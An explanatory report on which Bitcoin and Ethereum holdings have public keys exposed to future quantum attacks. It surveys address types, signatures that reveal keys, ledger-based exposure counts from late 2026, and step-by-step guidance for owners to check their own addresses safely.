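Some developers objected to the Taproot upgrade before it took effect. In March 2021, a message on Bitcoin's developer mailing list relayed Mark Friedenbach's argument that if quantum computers arrived while most keys were still behind hashes, the network could pause, develop a fix and then resume. With Taproot's visible keys, he argued, thieves might do damage that no later fix could undo. According to the message, the features meant to take advantage of visible keys could also work with hashed ones, but would need more computation and more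 data passing between the parties.

Andrew Poelstra, director of research at the Bitcoin company Blockstream, thought this greatly overstated the protection from hashing keys. He called Wuille's estimate that 37% of the supply was at risk "a dramatic understatement" and expected the real share to be close to 100%. He pointed out that most wallets can produce an extended public key, a string from which software can compute all of an account's public keys, and that people don't keep these strings secret. He also argued that Taproot outputs resist quantum attack better than older ones, because Q already contains a hash of the internal key.

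That last argument doesn't hold under Bitcoin's present rules, because a thief needs only the private key for Q. The hash inside Q could become useful if the network first disabled the key path and then required owners to prove that they knew what went into Q. Poelstra's point about extended public keys is stronger, but it concerns attackers who have obtained one from a device, a file or a company. The hash still hides the public key from someone who has only the ledger.

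The designers and Poelstra considered whether hashing protects Bitcoin as a whole, and a currency is in serious trouble if thieves can take a third of the coins, even if the rest are safe. An individual owner has a simpler choice. A bc1q address costs about the same to use as a bc1p address and keeps the public key off the ledger until the first spend, which makes it the right choice for bunker mode.

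### How one payment exposes the rest

An owner can give the same bc1q address to twenty customers without revealing its public key. But if the owner spends only some of the coins, the transaction reveals the key while the rest are still at that address.

Suppose Alice has a bc1q address, A, and receives 1 BTC there in each of January, March and June. The ledger then contains three outputs, each locked to the same 20-byte hash. In July she makes a 0.4 BTC payment. Her wallet picks the March output and builds a transaction that includes A's public key and a signature.

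Bitcoin does not allow anyone to spend part of an output, so the whole 1 BTC goes into the transaction. The seller gets an output of 0.4 BTC, and Alice gets the rest back as change in another output. If she pays a fee of 0.0001 BTC, the change is 0.5999 BTC. Most modern wallets send it to a newly generated address, B, whose public key nobody has seen.

The January and June outputs have not moved, and the same key unlocks them. Alice therefore has 2 BTC behind an exposed key and 0.5999 BTC behind a hidden one, although all she did was pay a shop. The result would have been different if her wallet had built the transaction in another way:

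| What the wallet does in July | Left behind A's exposed key | Behind B's hidden key |
|---|---|---|
| Spends one output, sends change to B | 2 BTC | 0.5999 BTC |
| Spends one output, sends change back to A | 2.5999 BTC | Nothing |
| Spends all three outputs, sends change to B | Nothing | 2.5999 BTC |

The last row shows a payment combined with the kind of sweep that Drake recommends. It also works only if B is a hashed address. If a wallet sends its change to a bc1p address, the new address exposes its public key too.

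*How does post-quantum cryptography affect Central Bank Digital Currency?* (2023) states that an outgoing Bitcoin transaction always uses up everything at the address. In its example, the owner of an address with 10 BTC pays 2 BTC, and the wallet moves the other 8 to a fresh address as change. This is correct if the 10 BTC arrived in one payment. If they arrived in several, the wallet may leave some at the old address, as Alice's did.

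Any money sent to A later is exposed too. Babbush and colleagues compare past transactions to a "cheat-sheet", because anyone can hash the keys already published and see which addresses match. Once a key is published, its hashed address protects coins no better than P2PK does.

Addresses that look unrelated can contain the hash of the same public key. If someone loads one private key into two wallets, the first may create an address starting with 1 and the second an address starting with bc1q, both containing the same 20-byte hash. Spending from either address reveals the public key for both and exposes the coins at both, even though a search for the other address would show no outgoing payment.

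Shared wallets reveal more public keys than single-key wallets when they spend. For example, the first payment from a P2WSH address that requires two of three signatures must include the whole script so that nodes can check it against the hash. The script lists all three public keys, including the one whose holder didn't sign. Any coins left at that address are then as exposed as coins in bare multisig. If the third key also controls a single-key address, the coins there lose the protection of a hidden key too.

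### Keys exposed on other blockchains

A key can be public without appearing on Bitcoin's ledger. In August 2017, a group that wanted larger blocks created Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency that started from a copy of Bitcoin's ledger. Everyone who owned bitcoin at the moment of the split also owned the same amount of Bitcoin Cash, controlled by the same private keys.

Many people sold their Bitcoin Cash and kept their bitcoin. To sell, they had to sign a transaction on the Bitcoin Cash ledger, which exposed their public key there. If their bitcoin address has no outgoing payments, the key still looks hidden on Bitcoin's ledger. Long-term holders are therefore at particular risk of wrongly assuming that their key is hidden, because they correctly remember never moving their bitcoin.

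The split happened about three weeks before SegWit took effect, so this mostly affects addresses starting with 1 or 3 that were in use by summer 2017. The same thing can happen whenever someone uses one key on two systems. Babbush and colleagues cite Rootstock, a separate blockchain linked to Bitcoin, where deposits can expose a key across both. They also mention owners who share their public keys with outside services such as portfolio trackers, an exposure that may not appear on any ledger.

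### How much bitcoin sits behind exposed keys

In the March 2026 paper that Drake co-authored, Babbush and colleagues counted about 6.9 million exposed bitcoin. Using a public copy of the ledger, they treated everything in P2PK, bare multisig and Taproot outputs as exposed. For the hashed types, they counted an address if it had paid someone and still held a balance. The 100,000 largest exposed addresses held about 6.7 million of these coins, so a small number of owners could remove most of the exposure by moving their funds.

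The blockchain analytics firm Glassnode applied a similar test in May 2026 and got a lower total of 6.04 million bitcoin, or 30.2% of all those issued by then (*Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*). When the firm repeated the count on 10 November, the total had risen to 7.12 million, or 35.4% (Jones, 2026, *Bitcoin Quantum Risk*). This is the newest count available.

Comparing the two teams' counts can be misleading. Their spring counts, made about two months apart, differ by nearly 0.9 million bitcoin, almost as much as Glassnode's own total rose between May and November. Gershteyn and Alber also list counts of about 6.9 million by Coinbase, 7 million by CoinDesk, and about 25% of the supply by Deloitte in 2020. Together with Wuille's 37% from the time of the Taproot debate, these figures suggest that between a quarter and slightly more than a third of all bitcoin has been exposed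 for years.

All the counts based on the ledger miss keys that owners exposed through Bitcoin Cash or gave to a company, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. Babbush and colleagues may also overcount, because they assume that a thief who can break the keys in a revealed script can always take the coins. They concede that this is wrong in a few cases.

The table uses Glassnode's percentages to split the November total by cause. Its estimates for the early coins come from other sources. Babbush and colleagues put the P2PK coins at slightly over 1.7 million, and Gershteyn and Alber put Satoshi's at roughly 1 million. The figure for Taproot and bare multisig is approximate, because it is what remains after subtracting the P2PK coins from the total for types that show their keys by design.

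| Why the key is exposed | Bitcoin | Share of issued supply |
|---|---|---|
| Early P2PK coins attributed to Satoshi | about 1 million | about 5% |
| Other P2PK coins | about 0.7 million | about 3.5% |
| Taproot and bare multisig | about 0.2 million | about 1% |
| Reused addresses, exchanges | about 2.3 million | 11.6% |
| Reused addresses, everyone else | about 2.9 million | 14.2% |
| Total, 10 November 2026 | 7.12 million | 35.4% |

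Address reuse accounts for nearly three-quarters of exposed coins and for the whole increase since May. The share of coins exposed by design stayed at 9.6%, while the share exposed by reuse rose from 20.6% to 25.8%. Exchanges accounted for roughly two-thirds of that rise, though Glassnode may just have identified more of their addresses in the meantime. On 7 October, Drake asked the largest custodians to start planning. Five weeks later, there was no sign in the totals that the custodians had begun to act.

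Exchanges have reasons to keep the same address. According to Babbush and colleagues, doing so saves business customers from approving a new one each time, makes it easy to prove that the exchange holds the coins, and reduces fees. Galaxy Research also cites compliance. But other large custodians manage without reusing addresses. In May, only 5% of the bitcoin that Glassnode attributed to Coinbase had exposed keys, compared with 85% at Binance and 100% at Bitfinex and Robinhood. The figure was about 2% for Fidelity and zero for the American, British and Salvadoran governments.

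These figures also lend some support to the list of custodians that Drake named, according to Wise. The list includes Binance, Bitfinex and Robinhood, and the paper Drake co-authored links some of the largest exposed holdings to the same three companies. Glassnode warns against reading its data as a ranking of immediate risk or a judgement on any company's security. In November, the firm said of coins exposed through reuse: "Moving those coins to a fresh address ends this exposure."

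Many of the early coins may have no one left to move them. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that about 2.3 million exposed bitcoin, across all script types, are permanently lost or dormant. This includes Satoshi's coins, but they caution that P2PK coins are not necessarily lost and that many of the other early miners may still have their keys. The estimate is based on how long coins have stayed still, which is imperfect evidence. For example, the four early wallets that moved coins after the NSA's December announcement had been inactive for about seventeen years.

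The way the early coins are divided also complicates Drake's hope that a thief would go for Satoshi's first. Miners then earned 50 bitcoin per block, and many of these rewards still sit behind separate keys. To take a million bitcoin held in lots of 50, a thief would have to break about 20,000 keys one at a time. In the ranking by Babbush and colleagues, the bulk of the 50-bitcoin addresses begins at around position 6,000, so thousands of exposed addresses hold more bitcoin and take the same work to break. Those would be the better targets while an attack remained expensive. Satoshi's coins would therefore give an early warning mainly if the big custodians had already moved theirs.

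Taproot contributes least to the total of exposed bitcoin, despite the argument over its design. Address reuse has exposed more than twenty times as much. But Babbush and colleagues found that Taproot accounted for about 22% of Bitcoin transactions in 2025 and moved about 16.8 million bitcoin, counting the same coins each time they changed hands. *Quantum Disruption* predicts that the exposed holdings will keep growing as newer wallets adopt the format and people use it for tokens and collectibles recorded on Bitcoin. Owners whose wallets create Taproot (bc1p) addresses by default will add to those holdings even if they never reuse an address.

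## Which Ethereum accounts show their public keys

A Bitcoin wallet that sends its change to a new address puts most of its owner's coins back behind a hidden public key after each payment. Ethereum payments produce no change, so the remaining balance stays at the same address, whose public key anyone can now compute. An Ethereum account in use therefore normally has an exposed public key, and an owner who wants to avoid this has to work against the way the system is built.

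### One key for everything

Ethereum's ledger has one record per account. According to *Ethereum accounts*, each record has four fields: a balance in ether, a counter called the nonce, and two hashes that stand for any program code and stored data. Wallet apps create externally owned accounts (called ordinary accounts below), each controlled by a private key. Ethereum also has contract accounts, which have no private key; their code controls what happens to the funds.

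Balances of tokens such as the dollar-backed USDC are recorded in each token's own contract, not in the account's record. The contract lists how much each address owns. The owner moves tokens by signing an instruction to that contract with the same private key that moves the ether. If Carol has 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC at one address and sends a friend 5 USDC, her signature reveals the public key for both her ether and her remaining USDC.

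Babbush and colleagues describe this account model as "structurally prone" to attacks on funds at rest. Because the address is a hash of the public key, an owner can't switch to a new key and keep the address. Owners also have reasons to keep an address, since their loans, voting history and reputation are attached to it. Users can still avoid the exposure by abandoning the account, as Babbush and colleagues mention, so their conclusion that users can do nothing until the whole network changes its signatures is too strong. In bunker mode, Ethereum users abandon the account after every signature, which is a bigger nuisance than on Bitcoin.

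### What the nonce shows

An account's nonce starts at zero and rises by one with each transaction the account sends. It prevents anyone from submitting the same signed payment twice, but it is also a quick test of whether the account's public key is exposed. If an ordinary account's nonce is above zero, the public ledger contains a signature from that account, which reveals its public key.

A nonce of zero is good evidence that an account's public key is hidden, but not proof. A signature on anything other than a transaction also reveals the key, as Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration*, and several common kinds of signature leave the nonce at zero. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* (2026), a page on the project's official website, says that an account that has received ether but never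 sent a transaction has not exposed its public key. This is correct only if the account has not signed anything else.

The test doesn't work on contracts. A contract's nonce starts at one and counts the other contracts it has created, so a contract wallet that has never paid anybody will show a nonce of one, although it has no key to expose.

### Signatures that leave the nonce at zero

Many other blockchains, including Polygon, BNB Smart Chain and Base, copied Ethereum's account format. A wallet normally uses the same address and key on all of them, but each chain keeps its own nonce. Someone who has 20 ETH on Ethereum and once sent a few dollars on Base can therefore have an exposed public key even though their nonce on Ethereum is zero. Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016, creates the same problem as Bitcoin Cash, because early holders who sold it exposed the key that also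 controls their ether, even if they never moved the ether.

Using one account does not expose the public keys of the others in the same wallet. Wallet software computes a separate private key for each account from the seed phrase, the list of words that serves as the wallet's backup. If Carol's first account has signed hundreds of transactions, the public key of her second can still be hidden.

Owners also sign messages that never become transactions. Many websites let visitors log in with a wallet. The site sends a short text, the wallet signs it, and the site checks the signature against the address. The site's operator can then compute the account's public key from the signature, and so can anyone who later steals the site's records. This exposure is easy to overlook because logging in costs nothing and moves no money. It reaches fewer people than publication on a ledger, but it is harder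 to assess because the owner can't find out who has a copy. Some crypto organisations use voting systems that publish every signed ballot, which lets anyone compute the voters' public keys.

Exchanges may ask for a similar signature to check that a customer controls an outside wallet. Geudens (2026) argues in *How EU crypto regulation helps AI-era hackers steal Bitcoin* that European wallet-verification rules can expose Bitcoin public keys in this way. The argument also applies to Ethereum when the check involves a signed message. An owner who sets up a new account for long-term storage could expose its public key by proving to the exchange that they own it.

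Token permits are easier to overlook, because someone else puts the owner's signature on the ledger. Normally, an owner who wants a trading program to take tokens from their account first sends a transaction to approve it. A permit replaces that transaction with a signed message stating who may take the tokens, how many, and until when. The program submits the message and pays the fee, so the owner's signature appears in a public transaction even though the owner's account has sent nothing and its nonce has not changed. If tokens have left an address whose nonce is zero, a permit is a likely explanation.

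Even an ordinary transaction can leave the nonce at zero if it never gets into a block. For example, a payment with too low a fee may wait for days and then drop out of the queue. The ledger will have no record of it, but the nodes that passed it on will have received the signature.

### Authorisations that someone else submits

*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting an ordinary account run a contract's code while keeping its address. Ethereum adopted it in 2025. It lets wallets combine several steps into one transaction, limit what an app can spend, or have another party pay the fees.

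To use it, the owner signs an authorisation that names a blockchain, a contract and the account's current nonce. The owner doesn't have to send it. An app company, for example, can include it in a transaction of its own and pay for that transaction. Each node then takes the following steps:

1. It checks that the authorisation names this blockchain.
2. It computes the signer's address from the signature.
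3. It compares the nonce in the authorisation with the account's actual nonce.
4. If everything matches, it writes a pointer to the contract into the account and raises the account's nonce by one.

The transaction appears under the company's address, so the owner's account may have a nonce of one but show no sent transactions. The nonce is therefore a better test than the transaction list.

If a check fails, the node skips that authorisation and processes the rest of the transaction. The account's nonce doesn't change, but the signature is already on the ledger. This could happen to an account with a nonce of zero if somebody submitted its authorisation on the wrong blockchain. An owner can also enter 0 instead of a particular blockchain's number, which makes the authorisation valid on every chain where the account's nonce matches. Anyone who finds it on one chain can copy it to another.

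If an account's public key is already exposed, using EIP-7702 to add rules, such as requiring a second approval for large payments, would not keep out a thief who had computed the private key. The original key can still sign transactions after the account has taken on code, according to documentation from the Safe Foundation, the organisation behind a widely used contract wallet. The thief could therefore send the ether away directly, bypassing the new rules.

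| What the owner signs | Who can read the signature | Effect on the Ethereum nonce |
|---|---|---|
| An Ethereum transaction | Everyone | Rises by one |
| An Ethereum transaction that never goes through | Nodes that received it | None |
| A transaction on a compatible blockchain | Everyone | None |
| A login or ownership message | The website or exchange | None |
| A token permit | Everyone, once someone submits it | None |
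| An EIP-7702 authorisation that nodes apply | Everyone | Rises by one |
| An EIP-7702 authorisation that nodes skip | Everyone | None |

### Contract wallets

A contract wallet is a contract account whose code pays out when it receives enough valid approvals. Safe is the best-known example. Its contract holds the ether and tokens, along with a list of owners and the number of them who must approve a payment. The contract has no key of its own, so a Safe's exposure depends on how many of its owners have exposed keys.

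Take a Safe with 100 ETH and three owners, Ana, Ben and Chloe, any two of whom can approve a payment. Each owner is an ordinary account, and the contract lists them by address, so creating the wallet need not reveal anyone's public key. (Somebody has to send the transaction that creates it. If Ana does so from her owner account, her key is exposed from the start.)

Suppose only Ana's key is exposed, because she also uses her account for shopping. A thief who could solve the curve problem would compute her private key and sign a payment in her name, but the contract would reject it for lack of a second approval. To get one, the thief would have to guess a private key that matches Ben's or Chloe's address. Having two possible targets halves the expected work from 2^160 guesses to 2^159, which is still infeasible. Hidden keys therefore still protect the 100 ETH, even though one of the three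 owners' keys is exposed.

Now Ben uses his owner account to log in to a website, and the website publishes his signature. The thief can compute both private keys, sign with each and empty the wallet. Chloe's hidden key doesn't prevent this because the contract doesn't require her signature.

| Owners with exposed keys | What a thief needs besides a break of the curve | Protection of the 100 ETH |
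|---|---|---|
| None | Two guessed keys | Hash |
| One | One guessed key | Hash |
| Two or three | Nothing | Curve only |

In general, the hash protects the funds as long as fewer keys are exposed than the contract requires for a payment. Two owners have to approve the first payment from a two-of-three Safe, and they usually do so by signing, which exposes their public keys. A single payment therefore moves a Safe whose owners all started with hidden keys from the first row of the table to the last. Shared control protects well against a lost or stolen device, but by itself it doesn't make repeated spending safe if the curve fails.

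An owner of a shared wallet can also have a public key exposed while their account's nonce is still zero. Usually one owner collects the others' signatures and submits them together. If Ana submits a payment that Ben has approved, the transaction contains Ben's signature, which reveals his key even though his account's nonce stays at zero. Chloe didn't sign, so her key stays hidden. This exposes fewer keys than a Bitcoin P2WSH wallet, where the first payment publishes the keys of all three owners.

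Unlike an ordinary account, a contract wallet can also change its keys and keep its address. The owners can vote to replace Ana and Ben with new accounts that have never signed, and the Safe keeps its tokens and history. Babbush and colleagues recommend such wallets partly because they make it practical to change keys often. But a Safe can have add-on modules that allow accounts other than the owners to move funds, for instance to recover the wallet or pay small sums without a vote, and one exposed key behind such a module may be enough for a theft. If an owner is itself a contract wallet, someone checking the Safe has to look up that wallet's owners as well.

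### When an owner key is a passkey

Some contract wallets accept a passkey as an owner. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or computer stores and unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. These wallets generally use passkeys on the P-256 curve. Ordinary accounts can't use these passkeys because Ethereum requires their signatures to use a different curve, secp256k1.

Passkeys use a different curve, P-256, and their public keys are usually not hidden behind a hash. Ethereum's built-in check for P-256 signatures needs the public key as an input, so wallets commonly store the key itself in a contract, where anyone can read it before the passkey has signed anything. A new passkey should therefore count as exposed unless the wallet's documentation shows that the wallet stores only a hash of the key.

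If Ana's exposed key is on secp256k1 and Ben's is a passkey, a thief needs to break both curves to rob a two-of-three wallet. This would help if an attack worked only on secp256k1, but it is not much to rely on. The NSA flags both curves on its list, Google and Mozilla plan to move away from P-256, and Jin and colleagues count Ethereum's P-256 check among the parts a quantum computer would break. Chloe's hidden secp256k1 key currently protects the wallet better than a passkey would.

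### Staked ether

Validators propose new Ethereum blocks and vote on them. A validator is a program whose owner has locked up, or staked, at least 32 ETH and can lose some of it for misconduct. On 3 November 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 814,177 validators with 44.2 million ETH staked, more than a third of all ether.

Each validator signs its votes with a BLS key, which is separate from the keys of ordinary accounts. The owner has to publish the BLS public key when making the deposit, and it also appears in a public registry of validators, so no choice of address can hide it. Replacing the key is slow because the owner has to withdraw the stake and deposit it again.

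But nobody can use the BLS key to move the stake. When a validator stops, the network pays its stake to a withdrawal address that the owner has chosen, and breaking the BLS key doesn't change this address. A thief with the key could reduce the stake by making the validator appear to misbehave, but would need to control the withdrawal address to steal it.

A withdrawal address can be an ordinary account that has never signed. The network pays out without requiring a signature, so the account can receive its stake and rewards for years while its public key stays hidden. But Jin and colleagues found that 61% of staked ether, about 27 million ETH, returns to ordinary accounts with exposed keys, 14,115 in all. Most of the rest returns to contracts, above all the withdrawal vault of Lido, a service that pools its customers' stakes. By Jin and colleagues' figures, at most about 2% can belong to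 ordinary accounts with hidden keys. One likely reason for this small share is that stakers choose the account they deposited from, which had to sign the deposit.

An owner can't change a validator's withdrawal address after setting it. If that address's public key is exposed, the owner has to stop the validator, wait for the money, and stake again with a new address. People who stake through Lido instead hold a token in their own account that represents their share. The token's safety depends on keeping that account's public key hidden and on Lido's own contracts.

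A small group of 8,705 early validators, with about 278,000 ETH in total, has never set a withdrawal address. Their deposits identify a second BLS key by its hash. To withdraw, the owner must sign once with that key to choose an address. This exposes the key, but it is useless once the network has processed the change.

### How much ether sits behind exposed keys

Jin and colleagues, of the University of Pittsburgh and the company SeQure, made the most recent count, using a public copy of the ledger from 4 November 2026 with 345 million addresses. They treated an ordinary account as exposed if it had ever sent a transaction. They left out the contract that receives stakers' deposits and two addresses used to destroy ETH. Of the 76.7 million ETH not staked, exposed accounts held 54.6%, accounts that had never sent a transaction held 33.3%, and contracts held 12.0%.

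Combining these percentages with their figures for staked ether gives the following picture of the whole supply:

| Where the ether is | Million ETH | Share of all ether |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts that have sent a transaction | 41.9 | 35% |
| Ordinary accounts that have sent nothing | 25.5 | 21% |
| Contracts | 9.2 | 8% |
| Staked, returning to exposed accounts | 27.0 | 22% |
| Staked, returning elsewhere, mostly to contracts | 17.2 | 14% |

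Accounts with exposed public keys thus control about 69 million ETH, or 57% of the supply, including the stake that will return to them. The comparable share of bitcoin in the same month was 35.4%. The true figure for ether is higher by an unknown amount, because the count omits accounts that have exposed their keys only through permits, logins, EIP-7702 authorisations or activity on other blockchains. The 25.5 million ETH in accounts whose public keys appear hidden also includes some that nobody can spend, because an account whose owner lost the private key years ago looks the same as one whose owner is storing ETH carefully.

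Earlier estimates put more ether in exposed accounts. Gershteyn and Alber trace the often-quoted figure of 65% to a 2021 Deloitte scan, made before much of the supply moved into staking. For June 2026, they estimated that 50% to 65% of all ether was in exposed accounts, most probably 55% to 60%, not counting stakes. The November count puts it at 35%. Most of the gap arises because Gershteyn and Alber subtracted stakes and contracts from the total to estimate the ether in ordinary accounts, then assumed that nearly all those accounts had already revealed their keys. The November data give a similar total for ordinary accounts, about 56% of the supply, but well over a third of that ether is in accounts that have never sent anything. The November figure is better evidence on this point because it comes from a direct count.

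In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues looked only at the 1,000 richest accounts and found that those that had sent a transaction held about 20.5 million ETH. That is about half of what all exposed accounts held in November, so the exposed funds on Ethereum are also concentrated in a small number of accounts.

All of these counts leave open how to classify the 9.2 million ETH in contracts, which may depend on exposed keys, hidden keys or no keys. Babbush and colleagues searched the ledger for signs that an administrator could replace the code of, or take over, any of the 500 contracts holding the most ether. They found at least 70 such contracts, with about 2.5 million ETH. The method is rough because one of the signs, a record that a contract's ownership has changed hands, can also appear when an owner gives up control for good. The counts also leave out tokens, including the dollar-backed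 and similar coins on Ethereum, which Babbush and colleagues value at more than $150 billion.

Many exposed accounts have been inactive for a long time. Among the 4.45 million ordinary accounts with at least 0.1 ETH, Jin and colleagues found 1.24 million that had sent transactions, but none since November 2023. The Ethereum Foundation estimates that only about 0.1% of ether is both exposed and dormant. Those 1.24 million accounts would reach that share even if each held only the minimum 0.1 ETH, so the foundation must be using a much stricter definition of dormant, and its figure doesn't show how many owners would miss a warning to move their funds.

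Exchanges and custodians would be easier to reach. Using public labels and the reserve lists that some exchanges publish, Jin and colleagues linked at least 11.2 million ETH to 357 such companies. About 10 million of this was in 1,869 ordinary accounts, and 97% of that was behind exposed keys. Bitfinex had 1.6 million ETH in 21 such accounts, and Robinhood had 1.24 million in ten. If the companies moved the ether in these accounts to unused addresses, the amount of unstaked ether behind exposed keys would fall by almost a quarter.

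## How to check your own exposure

Owners can check most of their own exposure for free by typing an address into a block explorer and reading its history. They don't need to enter a private key or sign anything. The check can confirm that a public key is exposed, but it can't rule out exposure completely, because a company or website may have a copy of the key that no explorer shows.

### What the guides recommended

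In a post quoted by Geudens, Drake asked for "addresses whose pubkeys remain hidden behind a hash". That is the right standard, but owners can't directly look up whether an address meets it. On 8 October, Wise gave a simpler test, which is that the wallet must never have signed a transaction. This works for Bitcoin's hashed address types and most Ethereum accounts, but Taproot addresses can pass it even though they reveal their public keys before the owner has signed anything.

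In September, before Drake's post, *Which Bitcoin Wallets Are at Risk From Quantum Computers?* (Daodu, 2026) gave a better test. Owners check the type of address and whether they have used it before, where "used" has to mean spent from. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *Bitcoin's Quantum Risk Depends on Public-Key Visibility* named the same two factors, but cautioned that they describe only coins at rest and don't show how a holding would fare in other kinds of attack.

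The advice changed little after the NSA's warning. Daodu (2026) still wrote on 3 December that the main risk was to coins whose public keys are already visible (*What the NSA's New Encryption Warning Means for Bitcoin Holders*). EconoTimes' *Binance Explains Why Some Bitcoin Addresses Face Quantum Risk* reports that Binance drew a similar distinction that week between early pay-to-public-key coins and addresses that reveal the key only when the owner spends.

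Some companies have automated the look-up. The Paypers' *BitGo launches public Bitcoin quantum risk checker* describes one such tool from the custodian BitGo. The company had offered its institutional clients continuous wallet scoring since July, along with a way to move funds from exposed addresses to new ones. For Ethereum, Quantus' *Quantum Risk Checker* checks whether an address has ever sent a transaction and how much ether it holds. It combines the two into a score from 35 to 100 and a grade from F to A+. The balance may affect how attractive an account is to a thief, but not whether its key is exposed, so the line that says "Exposed" or "Not yet exposed" is more useful for checking exposure than the grade.

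All these tests use only blockchain data. In an article on 9 October, Geudens went further, saying that digital signatures as well as transfers reveal a key, and warning about sharing extended public keys (xpubs). He was arguing against European regulation, not giving instructions, but his article comes closest to a complete check.

| Source | Test | An exposed holding that would pass |
|---|---|---|
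| Wise | Has the wallet ever signed a transaction? | Coins at a new Taproot address |
| Daodu, September | What type is the address, and has it been used? | Bitcoin whose owner sold the matching Bitcoin Cash |
| Quantus | Has the Ethereum address ever sent a transaction? | An account that has signed a token permit |
| Geudens | Has the owner spent from the address, signed with it or shared an xpub? | Few, if the owner remembers every signature |

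### Checking without giving anything away

You need only a public address to check your exposure. Anyone who gets your recovery phrase (also called a seed phrase) can take your funds, so no legitimate check will ask for it. In *Ill Bloom Wallet Vulnerability*, Smith gave the same advice about an unrelated flaw, telling owners to check only a public address and never submit the phrase. Some mobile wallets had generated recovery phrases with weak randomness, and on 27 May 2026 thieves stole about $3.14 million from 431 accounts. Worried people who want a quick answer are easy to fool, and a warning about elliptic curves will worry many people.

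Criminals have already published software that poses as a wallet check. OSV's *Malicious code in wallet-scanner-pro (PyPI)* (2026) records a Python package that searched the user's files for recovery phrases and private keys and sent them away. GCVE's *MAL-2026-4219* covers wallet-security-checker, an add-on that supposedly gave AI assistants wallet safety tools. One of its tools asked for a private key "to validate". Version 1.0.3 also ran a hidden script on installation that read the folders where programmers keep login keys and Ethereum wallets. Version 1.0.1, published on 19 May, did not contain that script, so inspecting it carefully would not have protected a user who later accepted the update.

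A website that asks to connect to a wallet is also asking for more than it needs. Once connected, it can send the owner signature requests, which could include a permit to take tokens. Signing even a legitimate login request gives the site the account's public key, so an owner could expose a hidden key while checking whether it was hidden.

Scammers will probably offer some owners fake exposure checks. In September, Weiss Ratings' *Trezor Data Breach Raises Serious Security Concerns* warned that the leaked data includes the names and home addresses of people who bought Trezor hardware wallets, and that criminals could contact them by email, phone or letter, or in person. One obvious scam would be a letter offering a free quantum safety check.

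Looking up addresses in an explorer also carries a privacy risk. The operator sees the visitor's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and every blockchain address they look up. Someone who looks up eight addresses in a row probably owns all eight. This reveals no public keys, but it can show a stranger how much the visitor has and roughly where they live. It makes sense to start with the wallet's own transaction history, which often shows whether a public key is exposed, and to look up the remaining addresses on separate occasions through the Tor browser, which hides the visitor's IP address.

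People who run their own node can search their own copy of the ledger instead, which is more private, but not completely. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Core Privacy Flaw Can Link a Wallet Address to Its IP* that Abubakar Sadiq Ismail, a developer of the most widely used Bitcoin node software, matched a wallet address to the right node in all 30 simulations, for as little as 35 cents per attempt. The flaw puts no funds at risk.

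### List the holdings and who has the private keys

An owner can start by listing their crypto holdings and who controls the private keys to each. If coins are at an exchange or in an investment fund, a company has the keys and the customer can't run the check. Looking up the deposit address in an exchange account doesn't help much, because exchanges usually move deposits to their own larger wallets. The customer can ask the company whether it reuses addresses, or look for an outside estimate such as Glassnode's.

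For bitcoin that the owner controls, the list should contain every address that holds coins, including change addresses, which the owner may never have seen. Many wallets have a separate screen that lists addresses or individual coins. Owners can easily check the wrong address because most modern wallets show a new one each time they press "receive". That address will pass the check because it has no history, but the coins are at older addresses.

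The Ethereum list is usually shorter. It should include each ordinary account, the owner accounts behind any contract wallet, and the withdrawal address of any staked ether.

### Look up each Bitcoin address

1. **Read the first characters.** An address starting with bc1p is Taproot and fails whatever its history. One starting with 1, 3 or bc1q goes on to the next step.
2. **Find the total sent.** An explorer's page for an address normally shows how much the address has received, how much has left it, and the balance. The amount sent should be zero. If the page gives only the amount received and the balance, they should be equal.
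3. **Look for pending payments.** An outgoing payment that is still waiting for confirmation counts as a spend, because nodes have already received the public key.
4. **Check the split-off currencies.** If the address held coins in August 2017, the owner should look it up on a Bitcoin Cash explorer as well. Many of these accept the old address format. The amount sent should again be zero. Bitcoin Gold, which split off that October, needs the same look-up.

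In the earlier example, the explorer would show that Alice's address A has received 3 BTC, sent 1 BTC and has a balance of 2 BTC. Address A fails the check because it has sent coins, so all of the remaining 2 BTC is exposed. Her change address B would show 0.5999 BTC received and nothing sent, so it passes.

The number of transactions is a poor guide. An address that has received fifty payments and sent none passes, but one that has received one payment and sent one fails if anyone pays into it again. The small spam payments that many addresses receive don't reveal a key unless the wallet later spends them.

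A few holdings need extra checks. Owners of mining rewards from 2009 and 2010 should look up the script type in the original transaction, because the address shown can be misleading. If the type is "P2PK" or "pay-to-public-key", the public key is exposed. Each member of a shared wallet should also check whether they use their key anywhere else. Anyone who has loaded the same private key into two wallets has to look up both addresses.

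### Look up each Ethereum account on every chain

Most regularly used Ethereum accounts will fail this check immediately. It is mainly useful for accounts that the owner set aside and believes to be untouched.

1. **Look for outgoing transactions.** Explorers usually mark each entry in an account's history as "in" or "out". A single outgoing transaction is a fail, even if it was for a tiny amount or didn't succeed, because it contains a signature.
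2. **Check the nonce.** This counter should be zero for an ordinary account. Some explorers don't show it on the account's page, but they may list authorisations under EIP-7702, which can raise the nonce without an outgoing transaction. There should be none.
3. **Look at the token transfers.** Explorers often put these on a separate tab. Tokens leaving an account that has sent no transactions point to a permit, which is a fail.
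4. **Repeat the look-up on other chains.** The owner should search for the same address on the explorer of every compatible blockchain they have used. An account that held ether at the time of the 2016 split also needs a look-up on Ethereum Classic.

The token list can cause false alarms. Some token contracts let anyone record a transfer of zero tokens from somebody else's address, and a scammer can create a worthless token whose contract records transfers that never happened. The owner signs nothing in either case, so an entry is evidence of exposure only if it moved tokens the owner had. Scammers create these false entries so that their own address appears in the victim's history, where the victim may copy it by mistake.

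Many explorers and wallets can also show one address across several chains, but they usually list only current balances. If someone moved $50 to Base in 2024 and spent all of it, Base may not appear, even though the signatures are still on its ledger.

### Find out who has an extended public key

If an address passes these look-ups, its public key is hidden from the general public. Someone may still have it, most often because the owner shared an xpub.

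Most wallets compute their keys according to BIP 32, a standard that Pieter Wuille published in 2012. It arranges keys in a tree, where each key can produce numbered child keys, so a wallet can restore any number of keys from one backup. An xpub consists mainly of one public key from this tree, Q, and 32 bytes called the chain code, c. It is a string of 111 characters that starts with "xpub", or in some wallets with "ypub" or "zpub".

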